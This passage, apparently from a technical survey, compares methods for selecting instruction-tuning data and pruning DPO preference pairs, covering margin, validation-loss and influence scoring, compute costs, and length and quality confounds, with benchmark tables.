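| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 43.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 43.2 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 54.6 |

No method was significantly better than random selection. Six methods applied to two pools and two models gave 24 selected sets. If selection made no difference, about four would beat all five random sets by luck and about four would lose to all five. Five beat all the random sets and ten lost to all of them, so selection hurt more often than it helped.

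The pools were also highly redundant. Training on 10,000 random examples from either pool, 1% of one and about 2% of the other, gave between 70% and 89% of the improvement from training on the whole pool. The whole pool still beat the average random set in all four rows.

Xia and colleagues blame a lack of diversity for many of the failures. One method, IFD, ranks examples by how little the prompt helps the model predict the answer. On OpenHermes it picked very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. The researchers then sorted the examples into clusters and used four of the methods to choose the best from each cluster. The worst method gained 3 points on one model and 5 on the other. However, none of the eight resulting models beat the average result from random sets, so clustering mostly made up for the harm done by selecting on scores.

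A much simpler rule, taking long examples from each cluster, did better. It gave Llama3-8B higher scores than any random set on both pools, though it did not help Qwen2-7B. Part of the gain may come from training on more text, since ten thousand long examples contain more of it than ten thousand average ones.

Ivison and colleagues found one method, RDS+, that beat random selection at scale. They assembled 5.8 million examples and gave each method a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions from the target tasks. RDS+ averages a model's internal states over each example to get a vector, then picks examples whose vectors are close to those of the sample questions. It picks for each question and task in turn so that none dominates. The table shows average scores over seven tasks when each method chose 326,000 examples.

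| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, with equal shares from each source | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |
| A mixture that people had put together | 49.5 |
| All 5.8 million examples | 50.8 |

RDS+ matched training on the whole pool with 6% of the data, and beat that when selecting more than a million examples. Most other methods did worse than random selection with equal shares, which gained three points without scoring any examples.

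The success of RDS+ depended on its sample questions. On a second pool, Ivison and colleagues gave it only questions from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. The resulting model won 84.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4% for random selection with equal shares. But its average over all seven tasks was 67.3%, compared with 74.7% for the random set, because it had become much worse at answering questions about a text. Many studies of preference data test only on AlpacaEval, where this selection would have looked like a success.

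Results from 2026 are more favorable to selection, but they don't all agree. *H-MSAE* (2026) selected 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000 for quality and broad coverage of concepts. Its selection beat a random set and the whole pool at three model sizes. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selected subsets a tenth the size of the full data beat the full data on nearly every evaluation. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, compared methods that select data for a particular task. The combination that did best on average had an advantage when selecting only a few examples, but the advantage shrank as the number grew.

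*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) shows again that training on the whole pool can be a weak baseline. It compared random sets of 10,000 examples with three full datasets, using two models that were already instruction-tuned, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Weaker model: all | Weaker model: random | Stronger model: all | Stronger model: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
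| Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| WizardLM, 70,000 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| CoT, 100,000 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |

Training the stronger model on a randomly pruned subset beat training it on the full data every time. The examples may have been worse than what that model could already write, so training on fewer of them would have done less damage.

### Charging for the selection

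Selection also uses compute that could have gone into training. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put both costs under one budget, K:

cost of training on the chosen examples + cost of scoring every example ≤ K

Training a model on a text takes about three times as much compute as running the model over it. Scoring an example by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, only requires running the model. Scoring by gradients, which estimates how a training step on the example would affect the target task, takes about three times as much compute. If the scorer is as large as the model being trained, scoring the whole pool by gradients takes as much compute as training on it once.

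Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the same number of training examples, the gradient method gave the best results. For the same total compute, methods that need little compute, such as matching words or small embeddings, did best at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that perplexity scoring becomes worth its compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the scorer, and gradient scoring when it is about ten times as large. Reusing the scores helps, but a 7-billion-parameter scorer had to be used for 20 tasks before the gradient method did better than the alternatives.

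Ivison and colleagues also measured the compute used for selection, and found that RDS+ was worth it only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. The best number of examples therefore depends on the compute budget, and *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) optimizes the subset's size and contents together for a fixed number of training steps.

Filtering looks better for preference pairs under the same accounting. A DPO step uses six units of compute to train the policy on two responses and two more to run the reference model on both. A reward model of the same size can score the pair with two units. In a run with one pass over the data, scoring saves compute overall if it removes more than a quarter of the pairs. Training new scorers, as Gao and colleagues did, takes far more compute.

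### A thousand reasoning examples

The best-known recent claims for small training sets concern mathematical reasoning. The usual test is AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems for American high-school students, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Gemini model write its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two smaller models could solve. They drew 1,000 of the remaining questions, spread over 50 subjects and weighted toward long reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on different sets.

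| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Under equal conditions, the model trained on the full set solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected set. The selected set is often credited with a higher score, 56.7%, which Dohmatob and colleagues use to put it ahead of the full set. That score includes a test-time technique: when the model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference under equal conditions runs from 13 points in favor of the selected set to 20 points in favor of the full one. Selection cut training from 394 GPU-hours to 7, but it did not produce a better model.

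In *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 817 examples reached 57.1% on AIME. The same model reached 50.2% when trained instead on OpenThoughts, a dataset of 114,000 examples, and 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, below the 16.5% it had scored before training. The two larger datasets differ from LIMO's in their questions and solutions as well as in size. Ye and colleagues chose the 817 problems from tens of millions but did not train on that pool or on a random part of it. The result also depends heavily on what the model already knows, since an older Qwen model of equal size reached only 10.0% with the same 817 examples.

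In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied where the gains on AIME come from. They sorted the 30 problems by how well existing models did on them and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on random samples of up to 20,000 examples. They also tested two public models that other teams had trained from the same model, one on about 114,000 examples and the other on about a million. In most runs, each model had eight attempts at each problem.

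| Training examples | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (public model) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
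| 1,000,000 (public model) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |

The average over all 30 problems makes the first 1,000 examples look more sufficient than they are. They account for 41 of the 57 points gained with a million examples, or 72%, but only 43% of the gain on the 12 hard problems. Nearly half of the test problems are easy or medium, and the model almost always solves these after 1,000 examples. No amount of data helped with the four hardest. The 12 hard problems account for 14.5 of the 16 points that the average gains between 1,000 and a million examples.

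Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to what the problems require. For medium problems, the model mainly has to learn to reason at length and check its work, which about 500 examples of any kind of mathematics can teach. Hard problems have many steps, and the model has to get all of them right. On one geometry problem, a model trained on 1,000 examples solved the four steps 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time when tested on each separately. The product is 33%, close to the 37.5% it achieved on the whole problem.

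The rise on hard problems is interrupted by a drop from 52.1% to 47.9% between 10,000 and 114,000 examples, but this is a difference of only four attempts out of 96, so it could be chance. The two public datasets also differ from the smaller samples in ways other than size, such as their sources and mix of subjects, so the last two rows are weaker evidence about quantity than the rows above them.

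Sun and colleagues also tested selection directly by picking about 1,000 examples that most resembled the hard test problems, which gave selection an unfair advantage. Accuracy on those problems was four or five points higher than with 1,000 random examples, but using 2,000 random examples raised it more.

Dohmatob and colleagues explain this differently, using their theory of hard and easy examples. In their view, the base model is strong on most AIME problems, where a few hard examples are enough, and weak on the hardest, where it needs more data. But the theory is about the quality of the labeler, which here was Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, not the base model. They also have less to explain than they suggest, because the average in Sun and colleagues' data rises with more examples too.

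### What carries over to preference pairs

Preference data is probably redundant, as instruction data is. If a random 2% of a pool can bring most of the gain in instruction tuning, the strong result from a random 2,000 pairs on TL;DR is less surprising. Preference pruning therefore also needs to be compared with random selection.

Diversity also matters, but it has to include variety in how the two responses in a pair differ. A model can learn different things from two pairs with the same prompt if one contrasts a correct answer with a wrong one and the other contrasts a short answer with a long one. Pruning a whole dataset by margin may also remove most of the pairs for one kind of prompt, such as requests for advice, where both responses are often good. Pruning within each source or cluster of prompts prevents this and takes little extra work.

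Wrong examples do much more harm in preference data than in instruction data. Only 53.6% of the solutions selected in *s1* were correct by the paper's own check. *s1* kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning, and the model still improved greatly. A preference label contains no reasoning to learn from. At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight, so if a share e of otherwise similar pairs has reversed labels, the average push toward the better response shrinks to 1 − 2e of its full size. With 46.4% of the labels reversed, only about 7% would remain. However, a team can repair a reversed pair by swapping the responses, as Liu and colleagues did, while a wrong solution needs a new one.

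The quality of an answer also says little about the value of a pair, because the DPO loss depends on the difference between two responses. Suppose a judge rates responses from one to five:

| Ratings of the two responses | Best response as an instruction-tuning example | The two as a preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 and 4.75 | Excellent | Nearly a coin flip |
| 3.00 and 1.50 | Mediocre | Clear label |
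| 4.75 and 1.50 | Excellent | Clear label and a good response to move toward |

A filter like the one in *AlpaGasus* would keep the first pair and drop the second if it were applied to each response separately. It would still keep the first pair if it were applied only to the chosen response.

Selecting for difficulty is even riskier. *s1* removed questions that smaller models could already solve, and the corresponding rule for preference data would remove pairs that a reward model already ranks in line with the label. In the earlier example, 16% of labels are wrong, and the reward model misranks 13% of pairs and disagrees with 25% of the labels. The label is wrong in 0.16 × 0.87 / 0.25, or 56%, of those disagreements, so the rule would raise the share of wrong labels in the dataset from 16% to 56%.

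## Choose the score that ranks the pairs

To prune a dataset, a team needs a score for every pair. Five kinds of score are in common use, and they can rank the same pairs very differently. The table lists compute in passes, where one pass is the compute needed to run DPO once over the whole dataset. The figures are for a scorer as large as the policy. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model.

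| Scorer | Score of a pair | Extra compute | What else causes a poor score, besides ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' ratings | Rating of chosen − rating of rejected | None if the dataset has ratings | Large differences that cancel out |
| Outside reward model | r(chosen) − r(rejected) | 0.25 passes | Text unlike the reward model's training data |
| Implicit margin | β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) | 0.5 passes, plus training the scorer | A scorer with too little training |
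| Validation loss | −log σ(implicit margin), from models that did not train on the pair | 3.75 passes with six models | Wrong labels, or skills the model lacks |
| Influence | Gradient on the pair · average gradient on validation pairs | Days for a large dataset | Pairs the model already knows, or topics missing from the validation set |

### Ratings and outside reward models

Ratings are a weak check on labels because the same judge usually produced both. If GPT-4 overrates a wrong answer by two points, the pair can get a wrong label and a large margin, so pruning by ratings will keep it.

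Scores from an outside reward model can be used to check each preference label. The margin is positive when the model scores the preferred response higher, negative when it scores the rejected response higher, and near zero when the two scores are close. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from each of these regions, then repeated the test with implicit margins. The table gives win rates in per cent. The UltraFeedback column uses the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares responses against those of a weaker model than AlpacaEval 2 does.

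| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Outside margin: most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Outside margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Outside margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |

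Ambiguous pairs, with margins near zero, were only 3 to 10 points worse than random ones, while pairs with strongly negative margins, whose labels contradicted the scorer, were 14 to 57 points worse. A team should therefore look at the negative end first and keep the sign of the margin, since sorting by absolute size would put the most harmful pairs next to the clearest ones. Training loss does not help to find the harmful pairs. A model can learn a reversed preference as easily as a correct one, so the loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive.

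Deng and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result on HH to unfamiliar kinds of preference. Strong reward models also give the same pair different margins. Among several new responses, the pair with the largest margin under one model often had a margin near zero under another with a similar benchmark score.

### Why noise shrinks the learned weights

Deng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for keeping large margins. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the labeller adds a random error ζ to the true margin m. The labeller then prefers the better response with probability E[σ(m + ζ)], where E is the average over the errors.

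Suppose m is 2 and the error ζ is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Without the error, the better response would win 88% of the time. With it, the probability is the average of σ(4) and σ(0), which is 74%. That corresponds to a margin of 1.05, so training learns 1.05 instead of 2. Smaller margins mean smaller weights, which the paper calls parameter shrinkage.

Selecting pairs with large noisy margins has the opposite effect, because the errors in those pairs tend to be positive. If a team kept only the pairs with ζ = +2, training would learn a margin of 4. Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation offsets the shrinkage but needs regularisation or early stopping, because the weights can grow without limit when a model can rank every pair correctly.

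This argument supports pruning only to a limited extent, because shrinkage changes the size of margins much more than their order. Under the same noise, a true margin of 0.5 falls to 0.21 and stays below the larger one. In DPO, a team can also undo a halved margin without losing any data by halving β, which doubles the log-ratios for any given margin.

### Implicit margins and validation loss

Implicit margins are all zero before training, so a team has to train a scorer first. Deng and colleagues did this with little compute by running DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model with 2,000 random pairs. Its margins correlated strongly with those from a 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests a small scorer is enough for a rough ranking.

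*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* avoids training a scorer by using the implicit reward of SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model. This reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so it measures how probable each answer is under the model, which may have little to do with which answer is better.

For a single scoring model, validation loss ranks pairs in the same order as the implicit margin, because the loss is −log σ(margin), which falls whenever the margin rises. Keeping the pairs with the lowest validation loss, as Gao and colleagues do, is therefore the same kind of rule as keeping those with the most positive implicit margins. The scorer must not have trained on the pairs it ranks, because it could have memorised wrong labels.

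Both scores come from models trained on the dataset's own labels, so they can give high scores to pairs with flaws that are common in it. This may be why the implicit margin did so badly on TL;DR, where the 2,000 pairs it ranked highest scored 16 points below random ones. An outside reward model did much better there.

To test whether wrong labels explain high validation losses, Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But swapping every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong before the swap, 70% would be wrong after it, so many of the original labels could still have been wrong.

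Pruning by validation loss also removes skills. After Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the easier half of UltraFeedback, the model scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

### What six scoring models cost

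The six scoring models that Gao and colleagues use come from three random splits of the dataset, with one model for each half. Every pair gets three losses from models that did not train on it, and the average decides its rank. For 60,000 pairs and one pass over the data, the compute is:

- Training: six models × 30,000 pairs = 180,000 pairs, or 3 passes.
- Scoring: three models run over every pair, or 0.75 passes. This assumes that the team saved the reference model's log-probabilities during training.
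- Final run: half of the pairs, or 0.5 passes.

The total is 4.25 passes, while ordinary DPO on the full dataset takes one. Each later run on the pruned half saves half a pass, so pruning reduces total compute only after eight runs. With two scoring models instead of six, three runs would be enough, but Gao and colleagues found that more models gave better results.

Training a smaller model to score the pairs would cut the compute further. When Gao and colleagues ranked pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pruned data, pruning still helped, but a little less than with the larger model's own ranking.

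Scoring costs little compared with human labels. Gao and colleagues say that reproducing their method on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about eight hours on one H100 graphics processor. At a hypothetical $3 an hour, that costs $24, about as much as 36 human labels at $0.67 each. A fair comparison of training methods should account for the extra compute, but it is a poor reason for a team to buy more labels instead of scoring the ones it has.

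### Combining scores

An outside margin and an implicit margin fail on different datasets, so Deng and colleagues combine them. They choose a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each scorer, move any margin outside the limits to the nearest one, and turn the result into a probability that the label is right:

p = (margin − L) / (U − L)

For two scorers, the combined probability is:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

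If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, P is 0.93. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, P is 0.5, so a low probability from one scorer can cancel a high one from the other. The formula treats the scorers' mistakes as independent, so it counts a shared bias twice. A margin at the upper limit gives p = 1, which makes P equal 1 for any nonzero probability from the other scorer. A team should therefore cap p slightly below 1.

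The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. The on-policy pairs use UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Starting model and pairs | Random | Outside margin | Implicit margin | Combined | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
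| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Base, on-policy pairs | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Instruct, on-policy pairs | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

The combined score beats the better single score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Its main benefit is not having to know in advance which single score will work better, since the implicit margin did better on ordinary UltraFeedback and the outside margin did better on the on-policy pairs.

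This method saves compute. Scoring the pairs with the small implicit scorer and an outside reward model as large as the policy takes about as much compute as half a training pass over the full dataset. Training for two passes on a tenth of the pairs adds 0.2 of a full pass, so the total is about a third of the compute needed to train for two passes on everything.

Deng and colleagues found that pruning also helped with fresh, on-policy pairs. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote responses to 20,000 prompts, and the researchers kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. After the last round, the instruct model's length-controlled win rate was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% when it trained on all the pairs.

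*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins* combines the same two ingredients in a different way. Its authors start from the observation that a fully trained policy's implicit margin should equal the true reward margin. The gap between the two therefore measures how much the policy still has to learn from a pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* calls its version of this gap the alignment potential:

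M_AP = |r_chosen − r_rejected| − |implicit margin|

The absolute values protect against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy's implicit margin was −5.5, in favor of the correct one. Simple subtraction gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would rank near the top. Taking absolute values first gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the score would also be 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the policy badly wrong, so pruning could discard a pair that the policy needed to correct its mistake.

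Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In this score, β sets the balance between the outside margin and the implicit margin. A very small β ranks pairs by the outside margin alone, while a very large β puts the pairs with the smallest implicit margin first. Finding the best value requires trial runs, which take extra compute.

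The paper also shows how much new pairs can help when a dataset is small. It starts by training on 10,000 pairs, then adds either 10,000 ordinary new pairs or 10,000 selected from a newly generated pool. The figures are length-controlled percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and method | 10,000 pairs | With ordinary new pairs | With selected new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 29.8 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
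| Llama, SimPO | 28.5 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma, DPO | 54.0 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 56.9 | 66.4 | 66.9 |

Doubling the dataset with ordinary pairs added 7 to 13 points. Selecting the new pairs added another 8 points in one case and at most 1.3 in the other three. Some of the gain from doubling may come from the extra training updates, but at this dataset size, collecting more pairs clearly mattered more than the choice of score.

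### Influence on a validation set

Influence estimates how much training on one pair would change the loss on a separate validation set. An exact answer would require training one model with the pair and another without it. The usual approximation multiplies two gradients:

influence(d) = ∇L_val · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the DPO loss on pair d, L_val is the average loss on the validation pairs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A small training step on d lowers the validation loss in proportion to this product. Suppose a model has two weights and the validation gradient is (2, 1). A pair with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 3, so training on it should lower the validation loss, while a pair with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −1 and should raise it.

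For DPO, the size of a pair's gradient depends on σ(−margin) and on the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Influence is therefore close to zero if the policy already ranks the pair confidently, if the responses are near-copies, or if the validation set contains nothing similar, and you can't determine which from the score alone.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* tested influence on two small models with 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for training, 3,000 for validation and 300 for testing. Its authors divided the training pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group:

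- On the low-influence group, test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- On the middle group, test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.
- On the high-influence group, test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. The model was enlarging its margins on some pairs and losing others.

They therefore keep only the middle of the ranking and call the rule a truncated influence function. They attribute the poor results from the highest-scoring pairs partly to noise in the validation labels. Their derivation shows that such noise makes the ranking less reliable, but under its assumptions a high score should still be at least as good a sign as a middling one. Overfitting to a narrow set of pairs better explains why the top group did worse than the middle.

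Computing influence for this small experiment took almost ten hours on one H100 with a 1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, all of UltraFeedback would take about three days. The paper proposes two cheaper substitutes. One is the implicit margin. The other, LossDiff, compares a pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a model trained on the validation set:

LossDiff(d) = ℓ(θ; d) − ℓ(θ_val; d)

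If θ_val is one small gradient step from θ, LossDiff is approximately proportional to influence. The combined rule keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both substitutes. Scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes.

It is less clear how well the rule reproduces the selection by influence. Early in training, the two selections overlapped by 70% to 78%. On one model, after five passes over the data, the implicit margin had a correlation of only 0.06 with influence, yet selections by those two scores still overlapped by 55%. So a good part of any such overlap is probably chance.

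For the main experiments, the authors set aside 20% of UltraFeedback for validation and pruned the other 48,908 pairs. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval questions on which a judge preferred each DPO model to its starting point.

| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 ratings | Outside reward model | LossDiff and implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
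| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The combined rule beat a random set of the same size by 7 to 12 points on every model, which is strong evidence that the choice of pairs mattered. Its lead over the outside reward model is less convincing, because that model had only 1.4 billion parameters and was much weaker than the one Deng and colleagues used.

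The rule also worked despite bad validation labels. With 40% of them flipped, Llama still reached 80.4%, compared with 78.4% when trained on all the pairs. The discarded pairs did harm only when mixed with better ones. Llama trained on them alone beat its starting point 61% of the time.

More data from the same source did not help. Adding the 12,227 validation pairs to the training set lowered Llama's win rate from 78.4% to 73.2% and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Generating new pairs with RS-DPO worked better. In this method, the model writes eight responses to each prompt and an outside reward model picks the pairs. RS-DPO reached 74.1% with Qwen, compared with 71.5% for the pruned set, and 84.8% with Llama, compared with 87.1% for the pruned set. Preparing the new pairs took about twice as long as scoring the existing ones.

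That timing excludes training the scorers. The pruning method needs one pass over the training set, a quarter of a pass on the validation set and about half a pass for scoring. It then trains for two passes over 64% of the pairs, which brings the total to about three passes, compared with two for ordinary training.

### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

The central claim of *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* is that a pair can help one model and harm another. The paper found that the pairs selected for two Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families. However, this doesn't prove that pairs selected for one model would harm another. Training one model on pairs selected for another would test that directly.

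Existing tests suggest that ranking pairs with a different model from the one being trained has a modest effect. Gao and colleagues found only a small loss when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one. Deng and colleagues used a small Llama model as their implicit scorer. Training on the 10% of pairs they selected, rather than on all of them, raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 18.0% to 26.0% and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 39.7% to 46.2%. So a team can start with a small or borrowed scorer. Scoring with the model it plans to train is an optional improvement that matters most when the team wants to keep pairs near the limit of that model's ability.

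### Better chosen responses

A large margin can come from an unusually good chosen response or an unusually bad rejected one. Pairs with large margins therefore tend to have better chosen responses. A gain that seems to come from clearer preferences may instead come from better examples to imitate.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the effects of quality and margin. It scored UltraFeedback responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and built training sets with different combinations of the two. It then kept the chosen responses fixed and swapped the rejected ones to change the margin. The win rates are length-controlled and measured on AlpacaEval 2.

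| Chosen responses | Average score of chosen | Average margin | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Set A, closer rejected responses | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Set B | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Set B, worse rejected responses | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Set C | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |

In their original form, set A has a larger margin than set B and a win rate 4.6 points higher. Giving set A closer rejected responses makes the margins fairly similar but lowers its win rate by only 1.4 points. The remaining 3.2 points, about 70% of the difference, probably come mostly from set A's chosen responses being better. Sets A and C have nearly the same margin, yet their win rates differ by 8.7 points.

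Theory points the same way. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

DPO therefore shifts probability toward responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. It can't directly promote excellent responses that the dataset doesn't contain. In a related experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. DPO with the same chosen responses and rejected ones newly sampled from the policy reached 37.6%, so the comparisons added less than two points.

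These results don't show that ambiguity is harmless, because true near-ties have much smaller margins than any of the averages in the table. The smallest average is 1.34, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means the better response wins 79% of the time.

A team can check its scorer by fine-tuning one model on only the chosen responses from the pruned set and another on those from a random set of the same size. If the pruned set beats the random set by as much as it did under DPO, the scorer has mostly found better responses. The team could look for good responses directly, or use a stronger model to write them. To isolate the effect of clarity, the team can sort the pairs into bands by the score of the chosen response and keep the same share of each band, taking the pairs with the largest margins within it.

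### Longer chosen responses

Length can produce a false gain in the same way. Judges and reward models often favor long answers, so pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one get large margins. Length also affects implicit margins directly, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 400-token chosen response then has a log-ratio of 4, and a 100-token rejected response has a log-ratio of 1. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3, all of it due to length. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes this effect, but not the bias toward long answers in judges and reward models.

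The published gains often shrink after a correction for length. The 16.4-point gain that Gao and colleagues reported for Mistral-7B falls to 12.0. For Qwen-2.5-14B, Deng and colleagues' selection gained 2.9 points before the correction and 0.2 after. The influence experiments used weaker safeguards, a 512-token limit on answers and an instruction to the judge to ignore length, and their win rates are not corrected for it.

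The remedy is again to prune within bands, here based on the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected response. If the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of the pairs in the full dataset, it should be the longer one in about 60% of the pairs in the pruned set. Otherwise the policy may learn from the selection itself that longer answers are better.

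## Decide how much to cut

Once every pair has a score, a team must choose the retained fraction, the share of pairs it keeps. Published recommendations range from 10% to 81%.

Wrong labels alone justify only a moderate cut. In the earlier example, 16% of the labels are wrong and the reward model misranks 13% of the pairs, so it disagrees with 25% of the labels. If a team drops that 25%, the share of wrong labels among the rest falls to 0.16 × 0.13 / 0.75, or about 3%. A deeper cut can remove at most that last 3%, so it needs another justification. With a weaker reward model that misranks 30% of the pairs, the team would drop 36% of the data, and about 8% of the remaining labels would be wrong. Both results are optimistic, because they assume that the reward model and the annotators make independent mistakes.

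### Selective DPO

The best-known argument for a deeper cut starts from the order in which models learn pairs. Gao and colleagues held 300 UltraFeedback pairs out of training and recorded a "learned step" for each, the training step after which the implicit margin stays above 0.4, so that the model gives the label a probability of at least 60%. They repeated this across 40 runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten training subsets per model. Pairs learned late in one run were mostly learned late in the others.

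Measuring learned steps requires testing the model after every update, so the paper uses validation loss instead. For each of the four models, the average validation loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 or 0.93. Pairs were learned in a consistent order across runs, which shows that difficulty is partly a property of the pair. The order doesn't show why a pair is difficult, since a mislabeled pair would also be learned late in every run.

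Their method, Selective DPO, ranks the pairs with the six scoring models described earlier and runs DPO on the easiest ones, those with the lowest average validation loss, in order of increasing difficulty. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well, so the order hardly matters. In side-by-side runs on UltraFeedback with four models, including the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4 points. These runs are fairly convincing because they used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO on all the pairs.

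The benchmark results below are win rates in per cent after training on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. WPO is a variant of DPO that gives pairs different weights.

| Training | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
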